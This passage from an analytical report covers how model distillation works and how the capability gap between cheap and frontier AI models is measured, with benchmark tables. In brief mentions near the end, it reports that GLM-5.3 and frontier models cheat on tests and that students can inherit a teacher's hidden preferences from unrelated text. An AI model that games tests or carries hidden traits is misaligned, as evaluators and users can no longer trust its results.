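L_S and L_T are the losses of student and teacher on ordinary text, where lower is better. N is the student's size, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B and the exponents are constants fitted to the experiments. The factor g measures how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it grows as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. Beyond some point the second term rises by more than the first falls and the student gets worse, which Busbridge and colleagues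 call the capacity gap. They found that a teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss.

In the same experiments, distillation beat ordinary training up to a certain amount of computation, which grew with the size of the student, but ordinary training always caught up with enough data. A developer who needs only one small model and has no teacher is therefore better off training it normally, since training a teacher first costs more than it saves. Sellers that already own a frontier model and want several cheaper ones stand to gain the most from distillation.

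Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Breaking the Token Ceiling*, where they distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into students with just over a billion parameters. Their fitted curve for the usual kind of student, which writes tokens, flattens at a loss of 0.94 bits per byte, compared with 0.86 for the teacher, so more training text would not close the rest of the gap. Students that write single bytes started worse but had a better limit of 0.90, although at that limit ordinary training did slightly better than distillation.

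Those two studies concern the first stage of training. For later stages, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, tested 25 teacher-student pairs of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics. The 14B student scored 77.7 percent with the smallest teacher and 87.3 percent with the largest. The 0.5B student did best with a 3B teacher, scoring 40.8 percent, but only 37.7 percent with the 14B teacher. Each result comes from a single run, so a difference of three points could partly be chance. Students larger than their teachers always outperformed them, which shows that a student can learn from a weaker teacher without being limited to its level.

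Developers see the same thing with frontier models. The researcher Nathan Lambert reports in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, had great difficulty improving their recipes by switching to the strongest available teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often worked better.

### Training for a single task

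A firm that needs a model for one job can also train a small one for it. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) did this for relation extraction, which means finding statements in a text such as who was born where or who employs whom. They trained five models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters on labelled examples, in 30 configurations, and compared them with frontier models of the time on nine benchmarks. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of reported relations that are right with the share of true relations that the model found. The best model under a billion parameters, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, averaged 0.83 on general texts. On the same texts GPT-5.4 averaged 0.69, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came slightly lower at 0.66. The tuned models fit on a single consumer graphics card.

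This is a fair result for a firm with labelled data and a fixed task, but the comparison favours the small models. They had trained on examples from the same datasets, so they had learned which relations the annotators counted and how they labelled doubtful cases. The frontier models received a minimal prompt with no examples, which is less help than a firm would normally give them. Christou and Tsoumakas say that small models are not intrinsically stronger, and point out that RoBERTa, a much older kind of text classifier, also beat both frontier models after training on the task.

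On fiction and biography, the tuned models' lead over GPT-5.4 depended on who had labelled the data. They scored 0.92 to GPT-5.4's 0.83 on a human-labelled benchmark. Their largest lead was on fiction labelled by GPT-4o, where a high score partly reflects agreement with another language model. Christou and Tsoumakas tested the specialised models only on the kind of text they were trained on.

Microsoft's model for Excel shows how a company can specialise a model without labelled answers. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub first built MAI-Code-1-Flash as a coding model. Suleyman reports that developers accepted its suggestions 10 percent more often than those of GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and that it used 10 percent fewer tokens in the median case. Microsoft then trained the same model further in a reinforcement learning environment for Excel. In such an environment, a model typically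 receives a task, works on it with the software's own tools and gets a reward if the result passes a check. Over many attempts, training makes the successful sequences of steps more likely.

This training uses no teacher model, so no teacher's terms or filters limit the result. The company needs realistic tasks and a reliable way to check the model's work. Microsoft is well placed to supply both because it owns Excel and can see what people do with it. Other companies with large stores of their own data, such as Pinterest, train open models on that data for much the same reason.

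Suleyman's comparison of the Excel model with GPT-5.6 covers only "the most common tasks". He doesn't give the test, the scores, the share of Excel work those tasks make up, or which of the differently priced GPT-5.6 models he means. The Excel model may still do worse on unusual workbooks, where a frontier model's broader training should help most, and the comparison doesn't apply outside Excel. A specialised model can equal a frontier model on the work its developers chose and still be far less capable in general. For example, the half-billion-parameter Qwen model can extract relations well but could not replace GPT-5.4 as a programmer.

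### What transfers poorly

Distillation seems to transfer knowledge less readily than method. The 2023 student models learned few new facts, and the twice-distilled Qwen model improved in mathematics but not in science. A small model has fewer parameters to store facts, and a few hundred million tokens of teacher text can cover only a small part of what the teacher knows.

A teacher's guidance also gets less reliable as a task gets longer. Song and Zheng cite experiments in mathematics in which a teacher became less accurate as it continued from longer stretches of the student's writing, mistakes included. A student trained to combine several specialist teachers can lose some of the abilities they had separately. Adding knowledge can damage other skills too. Thinking Machines Lab describes how a model trained on a company's internal documents loses some of its ability to follow instructions.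 The lab restores the lost behaviour by distilling it from the earlier version of the model.

Skills that the teacher's seller blocks hardly appear in the teacher's outputs, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests as a reason for Kimi K3's weakness in hacking tasks. Unwanted traits can pass to a student more easily. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which students picked up a teacher's hidden preferences from text on unrelated subjects, and more of this text made the preferences easier to detect. A developer who inspects the training text may therefore find nothing wrong with it.

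### The dispute over copying competitors

A developer needs only a customer's account to train on a model's written answers, so it can use a competitor's model as a teacher without permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling competitors' models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 or earlier. The agencies write that the companies used proxy services to get around geographic restrictions, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and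 extracted the models' written reasoning. They call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and believe it makes development faster and cheaper.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026). They are right that it is standard. The agencies themselves call it legitimate and useful, and Google, NVIDIA and Alibaba all describe using it on their own models. The complaint, however, is about taking a competitor's outputs in violation of its terms and hiding who was requesting them. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has used the issue to bring Congress and the executive branch into line.

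There is limited evidence on how much distillation has helped Chinese models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. This shows that the practice is widespread, but not how much it contributes. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures, which cover seven Chinese laboratories, measure distillation's role in China's AI sector.

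The extraction came to billions of tokens, hundreds or thousands of times fewer than the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B, so the companies can't have built their base models mainly from American outputs. But a few billion well-chosen tokens could matter a good deal in the later stages of training. By Lenovo's estimate, the dataset that turned a Llama model into a passable reasoner was only about 600 million tokens.

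Lambert says the benefit comes at the beginning of those stages. Developers use perhaps a million prompts with good answers to get a model reasoning in a new field, he says, but then have a great deal of work left, including more data, filtering and extensive reinforcement learning. As developers have expanded reinforcement learning, copied text has contributed less to final performance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, agrees and adds that Zyphra also distils, because paying human experts for the data is far more expensive and slow. Both writers know the methods first-hand, but they also work in the part of the industry that would lose most from a crackdown.

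Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable. Lambert thinks this is unlikely because Fable 5 came out too late to have affected the model. Interconnects' earlier analysis, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, examined the campaigns that Anthropic had described in February and found their probable effect "very mixed". It conceded that good data in a weak area can bring large gains and that nobody outside these companies knows how much other use went undetected.

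Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on a competitor's outputs mainly helps a laboratory catch up, and that overtaking requires better algorithms or data of its own. This is consistent with near-frontier models trailing the best ones by months. Nobody has published an experiment that trains the same model with and without a competitor's outputs, which would settle how much those outputs help.

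Blocking access may also matter less as open models improve. Lambert notes that developers can now distil from strong open-weight models, which are easier to work with than closed ones and don't require disguised accounts. The borrowing already goes in both directions. Hsiao (2026) reported in July, in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

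## Measuring the gap in scores, odds and months

Researchers express the gap between a cheap model and the best models as a ratio of test scores, a ratio of the odds of solving a task, or the number of months since the best models were at the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 came out within a day of each other in April 2026. On the same set of tests, V4 Pro scored 83 percent as high as GPT-5.5, had one-fourteenth of its odds of solving a given task, and was eight months behind the best models.

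### Ratios of index scores

News reports mostly use ratios. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6 percent behind American ones in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. Tunguz used the same kind of ratio, estimating from the Intelligence Index that six popular models averaged 77 percent of the best score.

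That index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in version 5.0.1, covering knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. If one model scores 46 and the best scores 60, the first earned about three-quarters as many marks on those tests, using the company's weights. A firm can't tell from these scores what share of the tasks both models solved, because the cheaper model may have solved some that the stronger one missed.

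Some of the marks are not shares of tasks. One test, AA-Briefcase, ranks models by Elo, a rating built from head-to-head comparisons. The index subtracts 500 from this rating and divides by 2,000 (Raschka, 2026). Ratings of 1,500 and 1,100 become 50 and 30 on a 100-point scale, so the lower score is 60 percent of the higher one. If the index instead divided the ratings by 2,500 without subtracting anything, they would become 60 and 44, and the lower score would be 73 percent of the higher one.

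Artificial Analysis also replaces tests that the best models have nearly mastered, and each replacement shifts all the scores. VentureBeat reported that top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below with version 4.0. For version 4.1, in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and gave more weight to agent tasks. On June 7, before that change, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) listed V4 Pro at 51.5 and GPT-5.5 at 60.2, a ratio of 86 percent. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives their scores after it as 44 and 55, or 80 percent, although the models themselves were the same. Comparing V4 Pro's old score with GPT-5.5's new one would give 94 percent, and comparing V4 Pro's new score with GPT-5.5's old one would give 73 percent.

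### From scores to odds

Even with the same models and the same scoring rule, a ratio of scores changes with the difficulty of the test. Item response theory (IRT) explains why. Psychologists developed it to compare students and exam questions, and AI researchers use it with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The simplest version gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty:

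> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

This is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 95 percent chance means odds of 19 to 1. In this formula the odds equal e^(ability − difficulty). When two models try the same task, its difficulty cancels out:

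> ratio of odds = e^(ability of A − ability of B)

So the ratio of odds is the same on easy and hard tasks. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 Pro has 800. The gap of 460 points corresponds to 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14 times the odds. The table applies that gap to tasks of three difficulties:

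| GPT-5.5 solves | GPT-5.5's odds | V4 Pro's odds | V4 Pro solves | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 199 | 14.1 | 93% | 94% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.3 | 57% | 60% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.07 | 7% | 13% |

A seller could truthfully advertise 94 percent of the frontier's performance by using the easiest tasks, but only 13 percent by using the hardest. Even on the easiest tasks, V4 Pro fails one time in 15, while GPT-5.5 fails one time in 200. The 77 percent ratio is just as ambiguous. For equally difficult tasks, a model with 77 percent of the best model's score has 1.7 times worse odds of success if the best model solves 60 percent of them, and seven times worse odds if the best model solves 95 percent.

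### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran V4 Pro in April 2026 on cloud GPUs with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and published the results on May 1. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that its setup worked. All the models in the agent tests used the same simple harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and the same token limits.

| Benchmark | Content | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | V4 Pro as a share of GPT-5.5 |
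|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% | 45% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% | 91% |
| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting tools in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% | 56% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% | 94% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% | 94% |
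| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% | 58% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% | 100% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% | 97% |
| Estimated ability | Points | 1,260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 | |

A plain average of the nine scores puts V4 Pro at 83 percent of GPT-5.5, but V4 Pro reached at least 91 percent of GPT-5.5's score on six tests and no more than 58 percent on the other three. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks, so that score is less certain than the others.

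DeepSeek's technical report presents V4 Pro as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's results agree on the five science and mathematics tests, where V4 Pro either beat Opus 4.6 or came within a point of it. But V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 tests. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The two estimates of the lag differ almost entirely because of which tests are counted. Two of the three tests with the large gaps, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, use tasks that their owners don't publish.

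Chance can't explain the larger gaps. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives standard errors for most of these results. GPT-5.5's 5-point lead over V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond is two standard errors of the difference, so the true gap could be quite small. Its 34-point lead on PortBench is almost six standard errors.

### Objections to a single number

CAISI gives five domains equal weight and divides each domain's weight equally among its tests. Of the nine tests in the table, one covers hacking, one covers abstract reasoning and three cover mathematics. The three tests on which V4 Pro did worst therefore carry half the total weight. A firm that uses AI mainly for science or mathematics would give those domains more weight and find a smaller gap.

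People may also suspect that an American agency chose tests on which a Chinese model does badly. CAISI says it committed to the tests before seeing the results. That rules out picking tests after the fact, but it doesn't show that equal weights are right. Outsiders also can't check PortBench, because CAISI wrote the tasks and keeps them private, though this means no developer could have trained on them.

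The ratio of 14 also doesn't appear in the table. Excluding the one test on which GPT-5.5 got everything right, the largest odds ratio calculated from the test scores is about 5, on the hacking puzzles. This is partly because each test mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose GPT-5.5 solves 99.9 percent of one half of a test and 50 percent of the other, or about 75 percent overall. With one-fourteenth of the odds on every task, V4 Pro would solve 98.6 and 6.6 percent, or about 53 percent overall. The odds calculated from the two overall scores differ by a factor of only 2.7, so a buyer can't apply the ratio of 14 directly to a benchmark score.

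The mix of difficulties doesn't easily explain the PUMaC results, where both models scored 96 percent. If the 55 problems were equally hard, the formula would predict 63 percent for V4 Pro. The model is probably better at mathematics than its single overall score implies.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that one number "of course" can't capture a model's capabilities cleanly, and that they chose it for simplicity. They argue that it works fairly well. They fitted the scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the resulting abilities closely tracked the length of task each model can complete, which was measured separately (R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). But some errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on a test with images, and Google's Gemini models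 did the opposite.

CAISI's version of IRT also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. Ho and colleagues instead estimate a separate slope, or degree of sharpness, for each benchmark, and Epoch AI does the same for its index.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from Ho and colleagues, and its formula adds a slope to the one that CAISI uses:

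> expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A steep slope means a small gain in ability raises the score a lot. The same ability can therefore produce very different scores on different benchmarks. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 mini an index value of about 142. The model solved 78 percent of one set of competition mathematics problems but 19 percent of FrontierMath, a much harder test.

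The scale's starting point and units are arbitrary, so the ratio of two scores is meaningless. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that it has no maximum. In data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159 and Baichuan-7B, a small Chinese model from June 2023, scores 90, but this does not mean that Baichuan-7B is more than half as good.

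A gap in points can be translated into months of progress or into task length. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points correspond to roughly seven months of progress. Epoch also says in its FAQ that when the index was new, a five-point gain corresponded to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. At that rate, a model eight points behind could handle tasks about a third as long.

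### From points to months

Epoch AI's best-known estimate is that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test this, it refitted its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted the open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the refits. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

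The average gap over the same period was 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares this with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. CAISI rated V4 Pro level with GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was the newest model. Epoch and CAISI therefore found gaps in ability of about the same size, although Epoch reported a lag of four months and CAISI eight.

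Much of the difference between estimates comes from how they convert scores into months. Progress at the frontier comes in jumps because companies release new models only every few weeks or months. In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, has 151.6 points. That falls between GPT-5, which reached 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 153.5 in November. K2.6 is eight months behind if the count starts from GPT-5 and five months behind if it starts from Gemini 3 Pro.

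*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), recommends fitting smooth trend lines to both groups of models and measuring the distance between them. This avoids having to choose between the model just above and the one just below for the comparison, but a trend line can hide a sudden change of pace. The article also distinguishes how long ago the frontier was at the laggard's current level from how long the laggard will take to reach today's frontier. The second figure is a forecast, and it is longer than the first if the laggard improves more slowly than the leaders did.

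The best models' monthly gains on CAISI's scale can vary a lot. If GPT-5 scored about 800 points in August 2025, Opus 4.6 beat it by 200 points six months later, and GPT-5.5 added another 260 less than three months after that. A two-month lag at the end of April 2026 therefore meant a much bigger gap in ability than a two-month lag the previous autumn.

### Why estimates of the lag disagree

Several writers have calculated much shorter lags from the Intelligence Index. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) measured how long each open-weight model came after the first closed model to reach the same score. The smallest gap on record was 2.2 months, for V4 Pro, and the widest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thezvi thought one could argue that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind,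 but only by ignoring its missing features and weaker generalisation.

| Model | Source of the estimate | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Tests that DeepSeek chose | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | IRT, with some unpublished tests | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
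| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | IRT, level with GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01 | Intelligence Index | about 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01 | Epoch's index | about 5 |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Epoch's index | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch AI | Epoch's index | 7 on average |

For the same model, the Intelligence Index gives a lag two to four times shorter than an IRT scale does. scaling01 argues that the index measures everyday usefulness better than general ability, because agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of its weight and it ignores difficulty. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, did best on that kind of work. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 in front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website. A firm that builds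 websites could reasonably conclude that K3 has no lag. But scaling01 notes that K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on Epoch's FrontierMath test.

scaling01's estimate of K3's lag on Epoch's index is provisional, because it mixes Epoch's results with scores that Moonshot published itself. The choice of index also matters for forecasts. scaling01's trend lines have Chinese models overtaking American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 and never doing so on Epoch's.

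Epoch AI's seven-month average for Chinese models and its four-month figure for open-weight models cover many of the same models, because most leading Chinese models have open weights. But the two figures cover different periods and use different rules. The seven-month average covers the whole period since 2023, including a 14-month gap before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024. The smallest gap was four months. For this average, Epoch AI also counted a Chinese model as level with an American one if it came within one point.

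An apparent trend can come from a change of method. CAISI's implied lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.2's July evaluation left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, and added a new hacking test. Of the eight tests the two evaluations shared, GLM-5.2 did clearly better than V4 Pro only on the hacking puzzles. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 42 percent on PortBench and V4 Pro at 44 percent, which is no real difference. Epoch AI's scores also change when it adds data. It had Gemini 3 Flash slightly ahead of GPT-5.2, at 152.9 points to 152.0, but in the May data GPT-5.2 led by 153.7 to 150.9.

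Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The gap in points rose from about seven to eight, an increase well within the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent lags on narrower skills, about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September and six to seven months on hacking in October.

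Cloutier, Kan and two colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think it is a mistake to measure every year's models on one set of tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), they divided the history into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and timed how long open models took to match the first leading closed model. Open models took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In the current era of agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2. The paper describes the time as halving with each era, but the fall from 8.5 months to six is less than a third. Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on the latest tests, yet the researchers still prefer Fable for their daily work.

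### Models that are not on sale

All these lags start from a model's release date, but the best laboratories have stronger models before releasing them. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to scaling01. Anthropic launched it in April as part of its Glasswing project and released the related Fable 5 in June. Counting from February instead of June would add three and a half months to the lag of any model that reaches Fable's level. Epoch AI says its own four-month figure may be too low for the same reason.

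Correcting for the delay between training and release matters less than it first seems if the question is whether the gap is closing. Cloutier and colleagues point out that long delays are not new, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Chinese developers also take time to release a model after training it, so only the difference between the American and Chinese delays affects the gap. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States might add about a month.

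scaling01 also calculated how long Chinese models would need to reach Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 points. The trend for Chinese models as a group crosses that level in March 2027, 11 months after the April launch. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai cross it in late December 2026, with a 90 percent range for Moonshot of November to February. These dates assume that progress continues at its recent pace and that the estimate for Mythos, which Epoch hadn't scored, is right.

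A firm choosing between models on sale can ignore unreleased ones. They matter more for a firm deciding how long to commit to a cheap model, because a stronger model that a laboratory has already built could go on sale within months and widen the gap.

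## Why public tests can make a cheaper model look closer

Cheap models tend to score closer to the best models on published tests than on unpublished tests. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026, is a well-documented example. In its launch post, *GLM-5.2*, Z.ai described the model's coding ability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" when the models use a similar number of tokens. It reported scores of 81.0 for GLM-5.2 and 85.0 for Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public test of command-line work.

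Three weeks later CAISI published its own results. It agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. But on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai had named. The table lists CAISI's scores in order of the gap. The last column includes one standard error, calculated from CAISI's error for each score.

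| Test | Content | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Lead of Opus 4.8 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | −2.1 ± 1.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | −1.5 ± 1.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.9 | −0.5 ± 2.8 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 95.5 | 97.3 | 1.8 ± 1.8 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 74.5 | 79.5 | 5.0 ± 4.2 |
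| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 9.1 ± 4.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 11.8 ± 2.5 |
| ExploitBench | Exploiting software flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 16.7 ± 1.4 |
| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting tools in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 19.0 ± 6.0 |

### Tests that most models have nearly solved

On the four tests where GLM-5.2 scores about as high as the other model, both answer more than 90 percent of the questions correctly, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher. PUMaC has 55 problems, so the 1.8-point gap between the two models is a difference of one problem.

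Including nearly solved tests in an average can make the models look closer. Across all nine tests, GLM-5.2 averages 71 and Opus 4.8 averages 77, so a seller could call GLM-5.2 91 percent as good. Without the four nearly solved tests, the averages are 50 and 63, and the ratio falls to 80 percent.

Every successful test seems to end up this way. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which someone writes a test that separates current models, developers work on it until most models pass, and everyone loses interest in it. An old test can still show whether a cheap model has reached a certain level. A firm that needs competition mathematics can reasonably treat GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 as equals, but those scores don't show how the two models compare on harder work.

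### Training on published tasks

SWE-Bench Verified consists of 489 real problems from 12 open-source projects on GitHub. The fixes are on GitHub too, so a model may have been trained on the answers, which researchers call contamination. PortBench avoids this because its tasks are private.

GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 12 points on the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, and by 19 on the private one, PortBench. Contamination could explain the wider gap, but PortBench is also harder for both models, which by itself widens a gap in points. Opus 4.8's odds of success are about 2.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on both tests. The comparison with GPT-5.5 points more toward contamination, since its odds are 1.4 times those of GLM-5.2 on SWE-Bench Verified and five times on PortBench. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the figures are 2.8 and 5.6. But GLM-5.2 may simply be bad at translating programs, which would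 also explain why it falls further behind these two models on PortBench.

A larger comparison supports this. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post by the team that runs the private coding test WeirdML, covers 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, the team measured how many months after the first closed model an open model passed each score threshold, usually set every 5 points. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On both sets, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

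The team suspects that developers of open models fail to remove all test material from their training data, train towards the tests, or both. But the public and private tests also differ in subject. All the study's reasoning tests are private, for example, so some of the extra months may reflect weaker reasoning rather than leaked answers.

### Which results developers report

Developers choose which scores to publish, and that choice can make a model appear to lead when it doesn't. Suppose two models are equally able, and chance alone typically moves the gap between them by 3 points on any test. If one developer runs 14 tests and publishes only the five results most favorable to its model, it will show an average lead of about 3 points, even though all the published scores are real.

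Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 on coding, and CAISI notes that the company published no results of its own for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. In July, Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). A week later, government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at hacking.

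Not every omission is deliberate, and developers do publish bad results. In October, Moonshot AI said in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that the new model "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models" across coding, agent and knowledge tests. But Moonshot published scores for Terminal-Bench Science, where K3.1 Pro got 38.1, compared with 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra and 63.3 for Claude Opus 5.5. It also cited its own coding test, which nobody outside the company can check. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 on that test, and its predecessor scored 55.95.

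### Tuning to a test's format

A developer can raise its model's score on a public test without training the model on the test questions. Cloutier and colleagues say this is easy to do by building many training exercises that closely resemble the test's tasks. The model then becomes good at that kind of task, but the skill may not extend to a firm's work.

K3.1 Pro's results fit this description in part. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, as measured by Artificial Analysis, was 67 percent, compared with 13 percent for Kimi K3 three months earlier. Its gains on tests of scientific reasoning and knowledge were only 2 to 5 points. Moonshot's own figures for the two Terminal-Bench tests show the same contrast:

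| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |

Opus 5.5 scores about the same on both tests, while K3.1 Pro scores 28 points lower on the science test. Training concentrated on general command-line tasks could explain the drop, but so could weak knowledge of science.

The wording of the prompt also affects scores. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. If the prompt helped only GLM-5.2, the model would trail Opus 4.8 in mathematics by roughly 4 to 9 points without it, instead of being level or ahead as in the table. Customers who ask questions in their own words may get the weaker performance.

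Models can also pass a test by breaking its rules. In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had reached correct answers by cheating (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Frontier models also cheat on tests, so this is a reason to check how any model reached its answers.

### Harness, effort and token budget

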